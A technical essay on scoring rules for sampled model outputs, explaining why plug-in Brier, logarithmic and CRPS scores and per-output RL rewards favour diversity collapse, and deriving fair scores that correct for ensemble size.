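# Scoring rules for sampled model outputs that do not reward diversity collapse

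## Judging a generator by a finite set of its outputs

A generative model produces its outputs by random sampling, so the same input can lead to a different output on every run. Weather services run a forecasting model dozens of times from slightly different starting points, and a language model can answer one question twenty times and give six different answers. People who judge such a generator rarely see the probabilities behind its outputs. They see a sample set, which is a finite number of outputs for the same input. Each output is a member of the set, and weather forecasters call the set an ensemble. A score turns the set into a number, and developers now use such numbers to train models as well as to rank them. If a score favours a generator with too little variation, training on it leads to diversity collapse, in which outputs concentrate on a few answers or forms more than the task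 warrants.

Suppose that each day has a 60% chance of rain. One generator outputs "yes" in 60% of its samples, which matches the true probability. Another always outputs "yes". A judge draws one sample from each generator per day and scores it by how often its samples agree with the outcome. The always-yes generator agrees 60% of the time. The matching generator agrees when both sample and outcome are yes (0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36) or both are no (0.4 × 0.4 = 0.16), for a total of 52%. The always-yes generator therefore scores eight points higher, even though it represents the chance of rain less accurately. In general, a generator that outputs "yes" with probability $q$ agrees with probability $0.4 + 0.2q$, which rises linearly to its maximum at $q = 1$.

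### Stated probabilities and samples

For forecasters who state a probability outright, this problem has an old solution. Waghmare and Ziegel (2025), in *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation*, trace it to Brier, who in 1950 looked for a score that a dishonest forecaster could not play, and to McCarthy (better known for designing the Lisp programming language), who stated the general condition in 1956. Write $S(P, y)$ for the penalty on forecast $P$ when $y$ happens, and $S(P, Q)$ for the average penalty when outcomes follow the distribution $Q$. The scoring rule is proper if

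$$S(Q, Q) \le S(P, Q) \quad \text{for all } P \text{ and } Q,$$

and strictly proper if equality holds only for $P = Q$. A forecaster who believes $Q$ then has no reason to state anything else.

The Brier score for a yes-or-no event is $(p - y)^2$, with $y = 1$ if the event happens and 0 if not, and lower is better. In the rain case its average is $0.6(1-p)^2 + 0.4p^2 = (p - 0.6)^2 + 0.24$, so an honest forecast of 60% scores 0.24 on average and a forecast of 100% scores 0.40. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability that the forecast gave to what happened. It averages 0.67 for a forecast of 60%, 0.98 for 90%, and infinity for 100%, since some days stay dry. *Language Generation with Strictly Proper Scoring Rules* (2024) points out that language models are initially trained on text with this score or a close relative of it. Propriety alone is a fairly weak requirement.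 The zero-one score, which depends only on whether the likelier side came up, is proper but not strictly proper. *Evaluating Probabilistic Classifiers* (2023) notes that it cannot distinguish forecasts on the same side of one half, so 51% and 99% get the same score.

The count of agreements fails even the weak demand. Averaged over the generator's samples, it equals the probability that the generator gave to the actual outcome. Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call this the linear score and show that it is improper, "despite its intuitive appeal", because it rewards concentrating probability at the peak. In their example, the truth is a standard normal distribution, and the honest forecast scores 0.28 on average, while a forecast confined to a narrow interval around zero scores almost 0.40.

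The Brier and logarithmic scores cannot be applied to samples until somebody decides which distribution the samples stand for. As Siegert, Ferro and Stephenson (2014) put it in *Evaluating ensemble forecasts by the Ignorance score*, "Our forecast is an ensemble, not a distribution". The obvious choice is to treat the frequencies in the set as the generator's probabilities, which gives a plug-in score. With the logarithmic score, this makes the average penalty of a perfectly correct generator infinite. Ten samples from the matching generator are all yes about 0.6% of the time, and if the day then stays dry, the penalty is infinite. For quantities such as temperature, the plug-in logarithmic score does not exist, because a finite set of points has no density. *Ensemble forecasts*, part of the documentation for the scoringrules software package, says that one must first assume a shape for the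 distribution between and beyond the samples.

The Brier score stays finite, but replacing the probability with a sample frequency makes this strictly proper rule improper. With a single sample, the frequency is either 0 or 1, so the squared error is 0 for an agreement and 1 for a disagreement. The average score is then the rate of disagreement, which is 0.48 for the matching generator and 0.40 for the always-yes one. Since lower scores are better, the rule favors the always-yes generator. Larger sets of samples shrink this bias but do not remove it.

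### What a score of a sample set is for

None of this makes the count of agreements a bad measurement. It estimates without bias how often a generator's outputs agree with events. It also measures usefulness correctly for a person who will draw one sample and act on it, and that person really is better off with the always-yes generator. What it cannot do is reward a generator for matching the truth. Unbiased estimation, the right incentive for the generator, and the usefulness of the particular set in hand are separate tasks, and success at one guarantees nothing about the others. (Add 5 to every value of a score with the right incentive, and the incentive survives while the estimate is ruined.)

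Forecasters call a score for a set of samples fair if its expected value, taken over both the outcome and the random draw of the set's members, is best when the members come from the same distribution as the outcome. Siegert and colleagues observe that a fair score, averaged over the draw of members, becomes a proper score of the distribution behind them. Any proposed score can therefore be tested by averaging it over the members and checking whether the result is proper. The count of agreements fails this test because it averages to the linear score, which is not proper.

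The conflict between incentive and usefulness appears in real forecasts. Siegert and colleagues took predictions of average European summer temperature for 1981 to 2010 from System4, a 51-member seasonal forecasting system run by the European weather centre ECMWF. They compared these with a "climatological" set, made of temperatures observed in other years. They fitted a normal curve to each set and computed the curve's logarithmic score. By this plug-in score, 29 past summers did better than 10 members of System4. They then derived a corrected score, which estimates what the underlying distribution would score with infinitely many members, and by that measure System4 did better at every set size. In another trial they shifted System4's forecasts by about 0.15 degrees, which can only make them worse. More than 20 shifted members still got a better plug-in score than fewer than 10 unshifted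 ones.

The corrected score and the plug-in score suit different purposes. Someone who must fit a curve to only ten members does get a worse forecast than the past summers would give. Siegert and colleagues say the correction is unwanted when the forecast derived from the actual set is being evaluated. scoringrules likewise treats the set as the forecast by default, because people who make decisions have only the members to go on. The correction is appropriate when a developer compares generators with different numbers of members or tunes a generator's parameters. Tuning is the case closest to training, and the plug-in score does harm there because the generator that minimises it does not match the world.

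Scoring a finite set can favor either too much spread or too little. For the fitted normal curve, the plug-in logarithmic score is best for a generator with too much spread, because members occasionally fall close together by chance, which brings a very large penalty. The plug-in CRPS, a common score for numerical forecasts, has the opposite fault. *Ensemble-size-dependence of deep-learning post-processing methods* (2026) states that it rewards overconfident forecasts. When Siegert and colleagues drew five members from exactly the right normal distribution, the average logarithmic penalty was almost 40% higher than that of the distribution itself.

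### Three meanings of diversity

Writers on language models use "diversity" to mean at least three things. Proper and fair scores directly address only one of them, which is spread over uncertain outcomes, such as tomorrow's rain. The samples should vary as the outcomes do, so too much spread is as wrong as too little.

A model that answers 17 × 24 twenty times may give 408 fourteen times and various wrong numbers six times. The true distribution puts all its probability on 408, so a proper score is best when the answers don't vary at all. The wrong numbers have no value in themselves, but variation can still help indirectly, because a fresh attempt may succeed where another failed, and because disagreement among the answers can warn a user that the model is unreliable on this question.

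The border between these two is not sharp, because whether a question counts as uncertain depends on which cases the judge averages over. *UpSkill* (Shah, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gives the hypothetical example of a model that believes the answer to a question is yes with probability 70% and no with probability 30%. The question has one right answer, so the model's "no" outputs are either all wrong or all right. But if the model's beliefs are well calibrated, yes is right for 70% of the questions on which it holds them, and a proper score averaged over those questions is best at 70/30. Averaged over repeated trials of one question with a known answer, the same score is best when the model puts all its probability on that answer.

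A generator's outputs can also vary among equally good answers, such as different valid proofs of a theorem, different programs that pass the same tests, or different decent poems about autumn. No real-world process draws one of the valid proofs at random, so the generator has no frequencies to match, and someone must choose a target distribution before a scoring rule can be applied. Lochab, Li and Zhang (2026), in *Uniform-Correct Policy Optimization*, argue for equal probability on every correct solution, partly because this keeps the most probability on working solutions in the worst case if some later stop working. Sinha, Elango and Liu (2026), in *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning*, favor probabilities proportional to reward. One could also keep the proportions of the original model. A proper scoring rule can reward matching any of these targets,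 but it can't determine which one to choose. Equal probability in particular depends on how solutions are counted, since two proofs that differ by a comma are two outputs but, most people would say, one solution.

Measuring accuracy does not detect a loss of diversity. *Evaluation Blindness* (Bajaj, 2026) describes a case from Pandey's work on deployed AI agents in which accuracy stayed between 0.86 and 0.88 over five evaluations while output diversity fell by a factor of 6.5.

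### Reinforcement learning with a reward for each output

Post-training, the stage after a language model's initial training on text, often takes the form of reinforcement learning. The model samples complete outputs, called rollouts. A checking program or a second model gives each rollout a reward, for instance 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an incorrect one. An update then changes the model's parameters $\theta$ so that well-rewarded rollouts become more probable. If $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability of output $y$ for prompt $x$ (the "policy"), and $R(x, y)$ is the reward, the aim is to maximise the expected reward $J$, and its gradient is

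$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\left[ R(x, y)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) \right].$$

Methods that estimate this average from rollouts are called policy gradient methods. They raise the log-probability of each sampled output in proportion to its reward.

Rewards mean more in comparison than alone, since a correct answer to an easy question is no great achievement. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which compares several rollouts for the same prompt. Each rollout receives an advantage, its reward minus the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation:

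$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \text{mean}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}{\text{std}(R_1, \dots, R_G)}.$$

If two of eight rollouts are correct, the average reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.43, so each correct rollout gets an advantage of +1.73 and each incorrect one gets −0.58. The update raises the probability of the two correct rollouts and lowers that of the other six, with a limit on how far one step can go. If all eight are correct, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. Although the method compares rollouts within a group, it rewards each one individually and doesn't score the group as a set. Two correct answers therefore get the same advantage whether they are word-for-word copies or entirely different arguments.

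If we train a model on the rain question with a reward of 1 for each rollout that agrees with the weather, then on wet days the yes rollouts in a group get positive advantages and the no rollouts get negative ones. On dry days, the same group would get the same advantages with the signs reversed. Wet days outnumber dry ones three to two, so the net push is towards yes at any current share of yes, and it ends only when the no answers are gone. Shah and colleagues draw the same contrast for their 70/30 model, where training on cross-entropy (the logarithmic score) encourages 70/30, while GRPO drives the model towards 100% yes.

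Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, give the general argument. Expected reward is an average of the rewards of single outputs, weighted by the model's own probabilities. This average is largest when all the weight is on the highest-scoring output, so if one output scores best, the optimal model produces nothing else. This remains true with better exploration, or with a reward that captures human preferences perfectly. They concede that in translation or summarisation one may care only about the single best output, but reply that the full distribution still lets users measure the model's uncertainty, and that the single most probable output is frequently poor. The concession seems right for arithmetic, where the model should collapse onto the correct answer, but collapse is an error when forecasting rain.

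The usual remedy is a penalty on the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far the model has moved from its original distribution $\pi_0$. With a penalty of weight $\beta$ the optimum becomes

$$\pi^*(y) \propto \pi_0(y) \exp\left( r(y)/\beta \right),$$

where $r(y)$ is the expected reward of output $y$. This does preserve spread, but not the right amount. Start the rain model at the correct 60%, where yes earns 0.6 on average and no earns 0.4. With $\beta = 1$ the optimal share of yes is 65%, and with $\beta = 0.1$ it is 92%. The penalty slows the drift away from the truth, and only an infinitely heavy one would stop it.

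The formula implies that equally good answers should keep their relative proportions, because they all have the same $r$. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) makes this point but adds that trained models become less diverse in practice. *Learning Dynamics in RL Post-Training for Language Models* (2026) also found that diversity fell steadily during training.

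Sampling partly explains diversity collapse. Lochab and colleagues studied training without a KL penalty, where a model that always gives the same correct solution scores as well as one that uses them all. A solution that the model already favours appears in more rollouts, so training raises its probability more often. For two correct solutions with probabilities $\pi_1 > \pi_2$, the expected change in $\log(\pi_1/\pi_2)$ at each step is proportional to $A^{+}(\pi_1 - \pi_2)$, where $A^{+}$ is the advantage of a correct rollout. The gap therefore widens, and once a solution's probability is far below one over the group size, it hardly ever appears and cannot recover. In a toy model with three correct outputs, probability ended up on the one that started ahead, or on an arbitrary one when all started equal.

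Sinha and colleagues derive a similar feedback loop even without sampling noise. Among equally good answers, the drift slows as errors disappear, because $A^{+}$ shrinks towards zero, so most of the narrowing should happen while the model still makes mistakes. Their claim that collapse is inevitable is therefore too strong as a practical forecast for such answers. A KL penalty opposes the drift, but a light one may not be enough. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that if the model cannot represent the optimum and the penalty's weight $\beta$ is small enough, any gain in the share of correct outputs outweighs closeness to the original model. The optimiser then settles on a narrow distribution that is correct slightly more often.

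## Yes-or-no forecasts made of samples, and the fair Brier score

The plug-in Brier score's bias towards certainty shrinks as the number of samples grows, and for yes-or-no events we can calculate it exactly with a little algebra.

Let an event have probability $p$ on some occasion. A generator draws $m$ members independently, and each is a yes with probability $f$. Write $z$ for the share of yes members and $y$ for the outcome, 1 if the event happens and 0 if not. The plug-in Brier score is $(z-y)^2$, and its error splits into parts:

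$$z - y = (z - f) + (f - p) + (p - y).$$

The first part is luck in the draw of members and the last is luck in the weather. Both average to zero, and they are independent because the generator draws its members without seeing the outcome. After squaring and averaging, the cross terms vanish:

$$\mathbb{E}(z-y)^2 = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p) + \frac{f(1-f)}{m}.$$

The term $(f-p)^2$ penalises a wrong probability, as it should. The term $p(1-p)$ is the uncertainty of the event itself, which the generator cannot change. The generator does affect $f(1-f)/m$, the sampling variance of $z$, which is largest at $f=1/2$ and zero at $f=0$ and $f=1$. A generator that starts at the true probability therefore lowers its average penalty by becoming slightly more certain than the truth warrants.

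To find where this stops paying, set the derivative $2(f-p) + (1-2f)/m$ to zero. For $m \ge 2$ the best value is

$$f^* = \frac{mp - \tfrac12}{m-1} = p + \frac{p-\tfrac12}{m-1},$$

cut off at 0 and 1. (For $m=1$ the squares of $f$ cancel and the expected score is a straight line, so the best $f$ is always at one end.) The second form shows that the optimum moves away from one half. With 10 members and a true probability of 0.3, the best generator outputs yes with probability 0.278. Jolliffe and Stephenson, in *Incompatibility of equitability and propriety for the Brier score*, a set of workshop slides from 2004, reached this formula while looking for the best-scoring forecast without any skill, to use as a baseline. For a true probability of 0.25, Ferro (2014), in *Fair scores for ensemble forecasts*, gives optima of 0 with two members, 0.17 with four and 0.21 with eight.

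The reward for this hedging is usually small. Away from the cut-offs it equals $(p-\frac12)^2/(m(m-1))$, which for 10 members and $p=0.3$ is 0.0004 on a score of 0.231. When Ferro compared seasonal rainfall forecasts from ECMWF and Météo-France, correcting the bias lowered the scores by about 5% and typically left their order unchanged. Where the order did change, the two forecasts were too close to separate statistically. Someone who only wants to compare two good systems can therefore often ignore the problem. But a tuning procedure that minimizes the average score over a great many cases can settle on the wrong $f$ even when the gain is tiny.

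The wrong $f$ does the most damage when events are rare. The formula is cut off at zero whenever $p \le 1/(2m)$. Ferro (2017), in *Ensemble verification and extreme events*, gives the case of 50 members and an event that happens 1% of the time, which lies exactly on that boundary. The ensemble with the best average score never forecasts the event and scores 0.0100. An ensemble with the correct probability scores 0.0101, even though about 39% of its sets would contain at least one yes.

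Some users need those yeses. *GenCast* (2023), a paper on a machine-learning weather model, describes a user who can prepare for bad weather at cost $C$ or risk a loss $L$. This user should prepare whenever the event's probability exceeds $C/L$, which is typically about 0.01 to 0.2 for severe weather. A user near the bottom of that range gets no help from an ensemble that always gives rare storms a probability of zero.

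### Removing the bias

The term to remove, $f(1-f)/m$, contains the unknown $f$, but the members themselves supply an estimate of it. Since $z$ has mean $f$ and variance $f(1-f)/m$,

$$\mathbb{E}[z(1-z)] = f - f^2 - \frac{f(1-f)}{m} = \frac{m-1}{m}\, f(1-f).$$

Dividing by $m-1$ gives exactly the unwanted term. The fair Brier score is therefore

$$S_{\text{fair}} = (z-y)^2 - \frac{z(1-z)}{m-1}, \qquad \mathbb{E}\,S_{\text{fair}} = (f-p)^2 + p(1-p).$$

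For every $m \ge 2$, the expectation is smallest only at $f=p$. It equals the Brier score of a forecaster who states the probability $f$ directly, or of an infinitely large ensemble. The correction is zero when all members agree and largest when they split evenly.

A little rearranging gives a more intuitive form. If the event does not happen and $i$ members said yes, the fair score is

$$\frac{i(i-1)}{m(m-1)},$$

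which is the share of pairs of members in which both were wrong. The same holds for the no members when the event does happen. Two independent draws are both wrong with probability $(1-p)f^2 + p(1-f)^2$, and that is the ordinary expected Brier score for a stated probability $f$. The pair form also explains why a single member is not enough: the Brier score contains $f^2$, and one draw can only supply an unbiased estimate of something linear in $f$.

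For ten members the two versions compare as follows.

| Wrong members out of 10 | Plug-in score | Fair score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.010 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.040 | 0.022 |
| 3 | 0.090 | 0.067 |
| 5 | 0.250 | 0.222 |
| 10 | 1 | 1 |

The correction matters much more when the sets differ in size. *Brier Score*, a page in the documentation of the scores software package, simulates 10,000 occasions of an event with probability 0.5. One ensemble has two members, each predicting the event with the correct probability, and the other has twenty members, each predicting it with probability 0.4. The biased ensemble gets a much better plug-in score, 0.272 against 0.378 (lower is better), but a worse fair score, 0.260 against 0.253. The plug-in score gives no incentive to hedge at $p=0.5$, since $f^*$ is also 0.5, so its wrong ranking comes entirely from the difference in the number of members.

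Sampling noise distorts the incentive only when it is in the forecast. In *On Calibration of Large Language Models* (2026), the noise is in the target. A method assigns a confidence $s$ that a language model will answer a question correctly, and the target is the model's true rate of correct answers $\mu$, which is estimated from $k$ sampled responses. This inflates the squared error by $\mu(1-\mu)/k$ on average, so the paper subtracts a correction of the same form as above, with $k-1$ in the denominator. Because the choice of method does not affect the noise in the target, the correction is the same for every method and does not change their ranking.

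### How forecasters arrived at the correction

Meteorologists first encountered the bias as a problem in comparing ensembles, and its effect on incentives became a concern later. They often report a skill score, which is one minus the ratio of the forecast's penalty to that of a reference forecast, usually the long-run frequencies of the event. A score of zero should mean that the forecast is no better than the reference. Yet an ensemble drawn at random from those same frequencies scores below zero, because it only approximates the probabilities that the reference uses exactly.

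Müller, Appenzeller and colleagues (2005), in *A Debiased Ranked Probability Skill Score to Evaluate Probabilistic Ensemble Forecasts*, tried two remedies. Replacing squared differences with absolute ones removed the bias, but the resulting score was not strictly proper. Their other remedy handicapped the reference by drawing it, too, as a random sample with as many members as the ensemble. Weigel, Liniger and Appenzeller (2007), in *The discrete Brier and ranked probability skill scores*, replaced the repeated sampling with a formula. For a yes-or-no event with long-run frequency $c$, the debiased skill score is

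$$1 - \frac{\text{average plug-in Brier score}}{c(1-c)\,(1 + 1/m)}.$$

They described the added term $c(1-c)/m$ as the intrinsic unreliability of a finite ensemble. They interpreted the ordinary skill score as a measure of the raw ensemble, and the debiased score as a measure of the forecasting system that produced it.

Tippett (2008), in *Comment on “The Discrete Brier and Ranked Probability Skill Scores”*, proved that the debiased score is an unbiased estimate of the infinite-ensemble skill when the forecasts are reliable, meaning that events happen as often as the forecast probabilities imply. In simulations with over-confident forecasts, the debiased score was too high. In the most over-confident case, where the ensemble mean had a correlation of 0.9 with the model's own members but only 0.3 with the outcomes, the debiased score was further from the infinite-ensemble value than the uncorrected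 score was.

This remedy cannot help with incentives because nothing in the formula's denominator depends on the generator under test. Among generators with the same $m$, judged on the same events, the one with the lowest plug-in score therefore gets the highest debiased skill score, even if it achieves this by hedging. For example, if an event has probability 0.25 on every occasion, a two-member ensemble that never forecasts it has a plug-in score of 0.25. The denominator is 0.281, so the debiased skill is +0.11, even though the forecast contains no information about when the event will happen. *Proper Scores for Probability Forecasts Can Never Be Equitable* (Jolliffe and Stephenson, 2008) suggests that the sampled reference might work better with a probability slightly different from the long-run frequency. That would remove the hedging ensemble's apparent skill, but the ensemble would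 still score better than an honest one.

The fair Brier score avoids this because it takes its correction from the spread of the ensemble under test. Ferro had published it in 2007, as part of a more general estimator. From an ensemble of $m$ members, Ferro, in *The effect of ensemble size on verification measures for binary-event forecasts*, estimates without bias what the Brier score would be with any other number $M$:

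$$(z-y)^2 - \frac{M-m}{M(m-1)}\, z(1-z).$$

Letting $M$ grow without limit gives the fair score. A developer can use finite values of $M$ to predict how much extra members would improve the score, or to compare a five-member system with a nine-member one at a common size. For the logarithmic score, an unbiased estimator of this kind exists only for $M$ no larger than $m$. Ferro, Richardson and Weigel (2008), in *On the effect of ensemble size on the discrete and continuous ranked probability scores*, then showed how the separate results were related and extended them to forecasts with several categories and to numerical forecasts.

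Fricker, Ferro and Stephenson (2013), in *Three recommendations for evaluating climate predictions*, shifted the focus from estimation to the forecaster's incentives. They call an evaluation fair if a forecaster who learned which measure it used would not wish to have issued a different forecast. Whether a plug-in score is fair depends on what the ensemble is meant to be. If it is a full statement of belief, with equal probability on each member and none elsewhere, the plug-in score is fair. The ensemble could also be a list of chosen quantities, such as quantiles of the forecaster's belief. They think people most often intend it as a random sample, and for random samples the plug-in score is unfair.

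Papers and software packages differ on whether to apply the correction. *Super-Resolving Coarse-Resolution Weather Forecasts With Flow Matching* (2026) reports fair scores so that ensembles of different sizes can be compared. *GenCast* deliberately keeps the uncorrected Brier score, to judge the finite ensemble as its users receive it. The `scores` package applies the correction by default, whereas `xskillscore`'s Brier score function leaves it off. Two tables headed "Brier score" may therefore hold different quantities. When an ensemble has only one member, `scores` returns the uncorrected value to avoid dividing by zero, which is sensible, but the uncorrected score is most biased at that size.

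### Ferro's definition and the whole family of fair scores

No score can make a forecaster prefer to issue a random sample. Given a belief about the outcome, each set of members has a fixed expected score, so a forecaster free to choose the members could simply issue the set with the best expected score. Fricker and colleagues therefore suppose that the forecaster has to draw members at random and can choose only the distribution they come from. Ferro includes this restriction in the formal definition of a fair score. A score is fair if, whatever the distribution of the outcome, drawing the $m$ members independently from that distribution gives the best expected score. It is strictly fair if no other distribution does as well.

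For yes-or-no events Ferro also found which scores meet the definition. Suppose the score depends only on how many members said yes, and always stays finite. Let $a_i$ be the penalty when $i$ members said yes and the event did not happen, and $b_i$ the penalty when it did. The score is fair if

$$(m-i)(a_{i+1}-a_i) = i\,(b_{i-1}-b_i) \quad \text{for } i = 0, \dots, m,$$

and $a_{i+1} \ge a_i$ throughout. (At the two ends, terms with a zero factor drop out.) If at least one of the inequalities is strict, the score is strictly fair.

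The equation comes from differentiating the expected score with respect to $f$ and setting $f=p$. This gives a sum over $i$ of the probability of getting $i$ yeses times the difference between the two sides of the equation. The sum must be zero for every $p$ between 0 and 1, which is possible only if each difference is zero, so the equations are also necessary. The inequalities then make $f=p$ a minimum. They are not strictly necessary, but without them the score would sometimes improve when more members were wrong.

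If the event has probability $i/m$, one more yes adds $a_{i+1}-a_i$ to the penalty in a fraction $(m-i)/m$ of cases, and one fewer yes adds $b_{i-1}-b_i$ in the remaining fraction $i/m$. The equation requires these two expected losses to be equal, so a fair score rewards neither adding nor removing a yes. The plug-in score violates the equation at $i=0$, where the left side is $m \cdot (1/m^2) = 1/m$ and the right side is zero.

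With a single member, the equations imply $a_0=a_1$ and $b_0=b_1$, so the penalty cannot depend on the forecast. Averaging single-member scores over a larger set doesn't help, because the average is still linear in $f$, so either its optimum is at an endpoint or every $f$ is optimal. The count of agreements therefore can't be repaired while each output is still graded separately against the outcome, and a fair score has to grade the members jointly.

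That still leaves many possible scores. If we also require the score to treat yes and no alike, and to run from 0 for a unanimous correct set to 1 for a unanimous wrong one, only the fair Brier score is left for sets of two or three members. With four, the penalties for zero to four wrong members are $0, 0, a, 1-3a, 1$, for any $a$ between 0 and 1/4. The fair Brier score is the case $a=1/6$. Setting $a=0$ gives a cruder rule, similar to a majority vote, with a penalty of 1 if at least three of the four members are wrong and no penalty otherwise. This rule is still strictly fair, because the derivative of its expected score is $12f(1-f)(f-p)$, which changes sign only at the true probability, $f=p$.

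### More than two outcomes

Many forecasts have several possible outcomes, for instance a season that is colder than normal, near normal or warmer. Ferro's extension treats each category as its own yes-or-no event and adds up the scores. If $z_k$ is the share of members in category $k$, and $y_k$ is 1 for the category that occurred and 0 for the others, the fair Brier score becomes

$$\sum_k \left[ (z_k - y_k)^2 - \frac{z_k(1-z_k)}{m-1} \right].$$

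Each term is best on average when the generator gives category $k$ its true probability, so the sum is best on average when the generator does this for every category. This works for unordered categories, such as the possible answers to a multiple-choice question, where the $z_k$ are vote shares.

When the categories have an order, the ranked probability score accounts for how far each member was from the outcome. It uses the same sum, but over cumulative events, here "colder than normal" and "near normal or colder", instead of single categories. Suppose the season turns out warm and five of ten members forecast warm. The fair ranked probability score is 0.22 if the other five forecast near normal and 0.44 if they forecast cold. The category-by-category Brier score is 0.44 in both cases. Replacing the sum with an integral over every possible threshold gives the fair CRPS for numerical forecasts.

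### The lone dissenter

In the table for ten members, if nine members predict a dry day, one predicts rain and the day stays dry, the ensemble gets the same perfect score as one whose members all predicted a dry day. This looks like a mistake, because the unanimous ensemble was surely the better forecast that day, and anyone who prepares for a 10% risk would have wasted money by following the other.

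Ferro's theorem shows that every fair score of this kind must give a forecast with one wrong yes the same score as a forecast with none, because at $i=0$ the equation reads $m(a_1-a_0)=0$. At $i=m$, the equation implies the same for one wrong no.

The reason is easiest to see with a rare event, of probability $p$. Suppose a lone false alarm adds $c$ to the penalty and a lone correct yes reduces it by $g$. If a generator moves from never outputting yes to doing so very occasionally, almost all the sets that change contain exactly one yes. The move lowers the expected penalty only if $pg > (1-p)c$. For any positive $c$, some events are rare enough to fail this test, and the best generator never outputs yes for them. The plug-in score has $c = 1/m^2$ and $g = (2m-1)/m^2$, so the boundary is $p = 1/(2m)$, as before. With 50 members, the best generator never outputs yes for an event with a probability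 below 1%, even though a lone false alarm adds only 0.0004 to the penalty.

The exemption doesn't let a generator raise false alarms without penalty, either. Suppose ten members each say yes with probability 0.1 to an event that never happens. On 39% of occasions exactly one says yes, and the score is 0. The score is positive only on the 26% of occasions when two or more say yes. Averaged over all occasions, it is 0.01, which equals $f^2$, the score a forecaster would get for stating a probability of 10%.

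To be fair, the score has to leave a single wrong member unpenalized. That seems well worth accepting when choosing or training a generator, but it makes the fair score a poor grade for an individual set. The problem is extreme with two members, because a split pair scores a perfect 0 whatever happens and only a pair that is wrong together is penalized. The fairness guarantee also depends on the members being independent draws. A generator that could make every pair split would score 0 every time without using any information about the weather.

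## Numerical forecasts made of samples, and the corrections compared

A forecast of tomorrow's temperature contains a yes-or-no forecast for every threshold: whether it will be at most 15 degrees, at most 16, and so on. The continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) adds up the Brier scores of all of them. If $F(u)$ is the forecast probability of a value no higher than $u$, and $y$ is the outcome, then

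$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \int_{-\infty}^{\infty} \left( F(u) - \mathbf{1}\{y \le u\} \right)^2 du,$$

where $\mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}$ is 1 if the outcome is at most $u$ and 0 otherwise. Lower is better, and the score has the units of the quantity itself, here degrees.

The same score can be written with distances. If $X$ and $X'$ are two independent draws from the forecast,

$$\text{CRPS}(F, y) = \mathbb{E}|X - y| - \tfrac12\, \mathbb{E}|X - X'|.$$

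The two forms agree because the distance between two numbers is the length of the interval of thresholds between them. With $F$ short for $F(u)$ and $I$ for $\mathbf{1}\{y \le u\}$, a threshold $u$ separates a draw from the outcome with probability $F(1-I) + (1-F)I$ and separates two draws with probability $2F(1-F)$. The first probability minus half the second is $F^2 - 2FI + I$, which equals $(F-I)^2$ because $I$ is 0 or 1. Integrating each side of this equality over all thresholds gives one of the two forms.

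In the distance form, the first term penalises draws that land far from the outcome. Alone, it would favour a generator that always outputs the median. The second term rewards spread, and its factor of one half sets the reward so that matching the true distribution is best.

### The missing payment for spread

With $m$ members $x_1, \dots, x_m$, the plug-in CRPS replaces both averages by averages over the set:

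$$\frac1m \sum_i |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m^2} \sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|.$$

The first average is unbiased. The double sum has $m^2$ terms, but $m$ of them compare a member with itself and are always zero. Only $m(m-1)$ terms measure any spread, so the average payment is $(m-1)/m$ of what it should be. A set of two gets half the proper payment and a set of ten gets 90%. The fair CRPS restores the full amount by dividing by the number of terms that count:

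$$\frac1m \sum_i |x_i - y| - \frac{1}{2m(m-1)} \sum_i \sum_j |x_i - x_j|.$$

Ferro and colleagues proved that the average plug-in score exceeds its value for an infinitely large set by $\mathbb{E}|X_1 - X_2|/(2m)$. This equals the excess of the plug-in Brier score, $f(1-f)/m$, integrated over all thresholds.

Suppose three members forecast 18, 20 and 25 degrees and the outcome is 21. The average error is 2.67, and the distances between members are 2, 7 and 5. The plug-in score subtracts 1.56 from the average error for this spread, which gives 1.11, while the fair score subtracts 2.33, which gives 0.33.

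Like the fair Brier score, the fair CRPS can be calculated from pairs of members. It is the average penalty over all pairs, where the penalty is zero if the outcome lies between the two members and otherwise is the distance from the outcome to the nearer one. In the example, only the pair 18 and 20 fails to straddle 21, and it misses by 1, so the score is 1/3. The fair CRPS is therefore never negative, and a member alone on its side of the outcome can lie any distance away without raising the score. Changing 25 to 250 in the example leaves the score at 0.33. This is a more serious form of the lone dissenter problem, and it is why some developers train weather models on a blend of the two versions called the almost fair CRPS.

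Summing over all pairs takes a number of steps proportional to $m^2$. The scoringrules package also lists forms that sort the members first and need about $m \log m$ steps. Each has a fair counterpart that is equally fast, so computing time is no reason to prefer the plug-in version.

### How narrow the best forecast becomes

For normal distributions we can calculate exactly how much spread the plug-in score takes away. Let the outcome have a normal distribution with standard deviation 1, and let the generator draw from a normal distribution with the right mean and standard deviation $s$. The difference between a member and the outcome is normal with variance $1 + s^2$, and the difference between two members is normal with variance $2s^2$. The average absolute value of a normal variable with mean zero is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$ times its standard deviation. Writing $c = (m-1)/m$ for the share of the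 payment that survives, the expected plug-in score is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}} \left( \sqrt{1+s^2} - \frac{c\,s}{\sqrt2} \right).$$

Setting the derivative with respect to $s$ to zero gives $s/\sqrt{1+s^2} = c/\sqrt2$, and hence

$$s^* = \sqrt{\frac{c^2}{2 - c^2}}.$$

With $c = 1$, as in the fair score, the best spread is 1. For the plug-in score, the table shows the best spread, how often the outcome would fall inside the generator's central 90% interval, and how much better the narrow generator scores than an honest one.

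| Members | Best spread (truth = 1) | Outcomes inside the 90% interval | Improvement in plug-in score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.38 | 47% | 11.8% |
| 4 | 0.63 | 70% | 4.1% |
| 8 | 0.79 | 80% | 1.2% |
| 12 | 0.85 | 84% | 0.6% |
| 20 | 0.91 | 86% | 0.2% |
| 50 | 0.96 | 89% | 0.04% |

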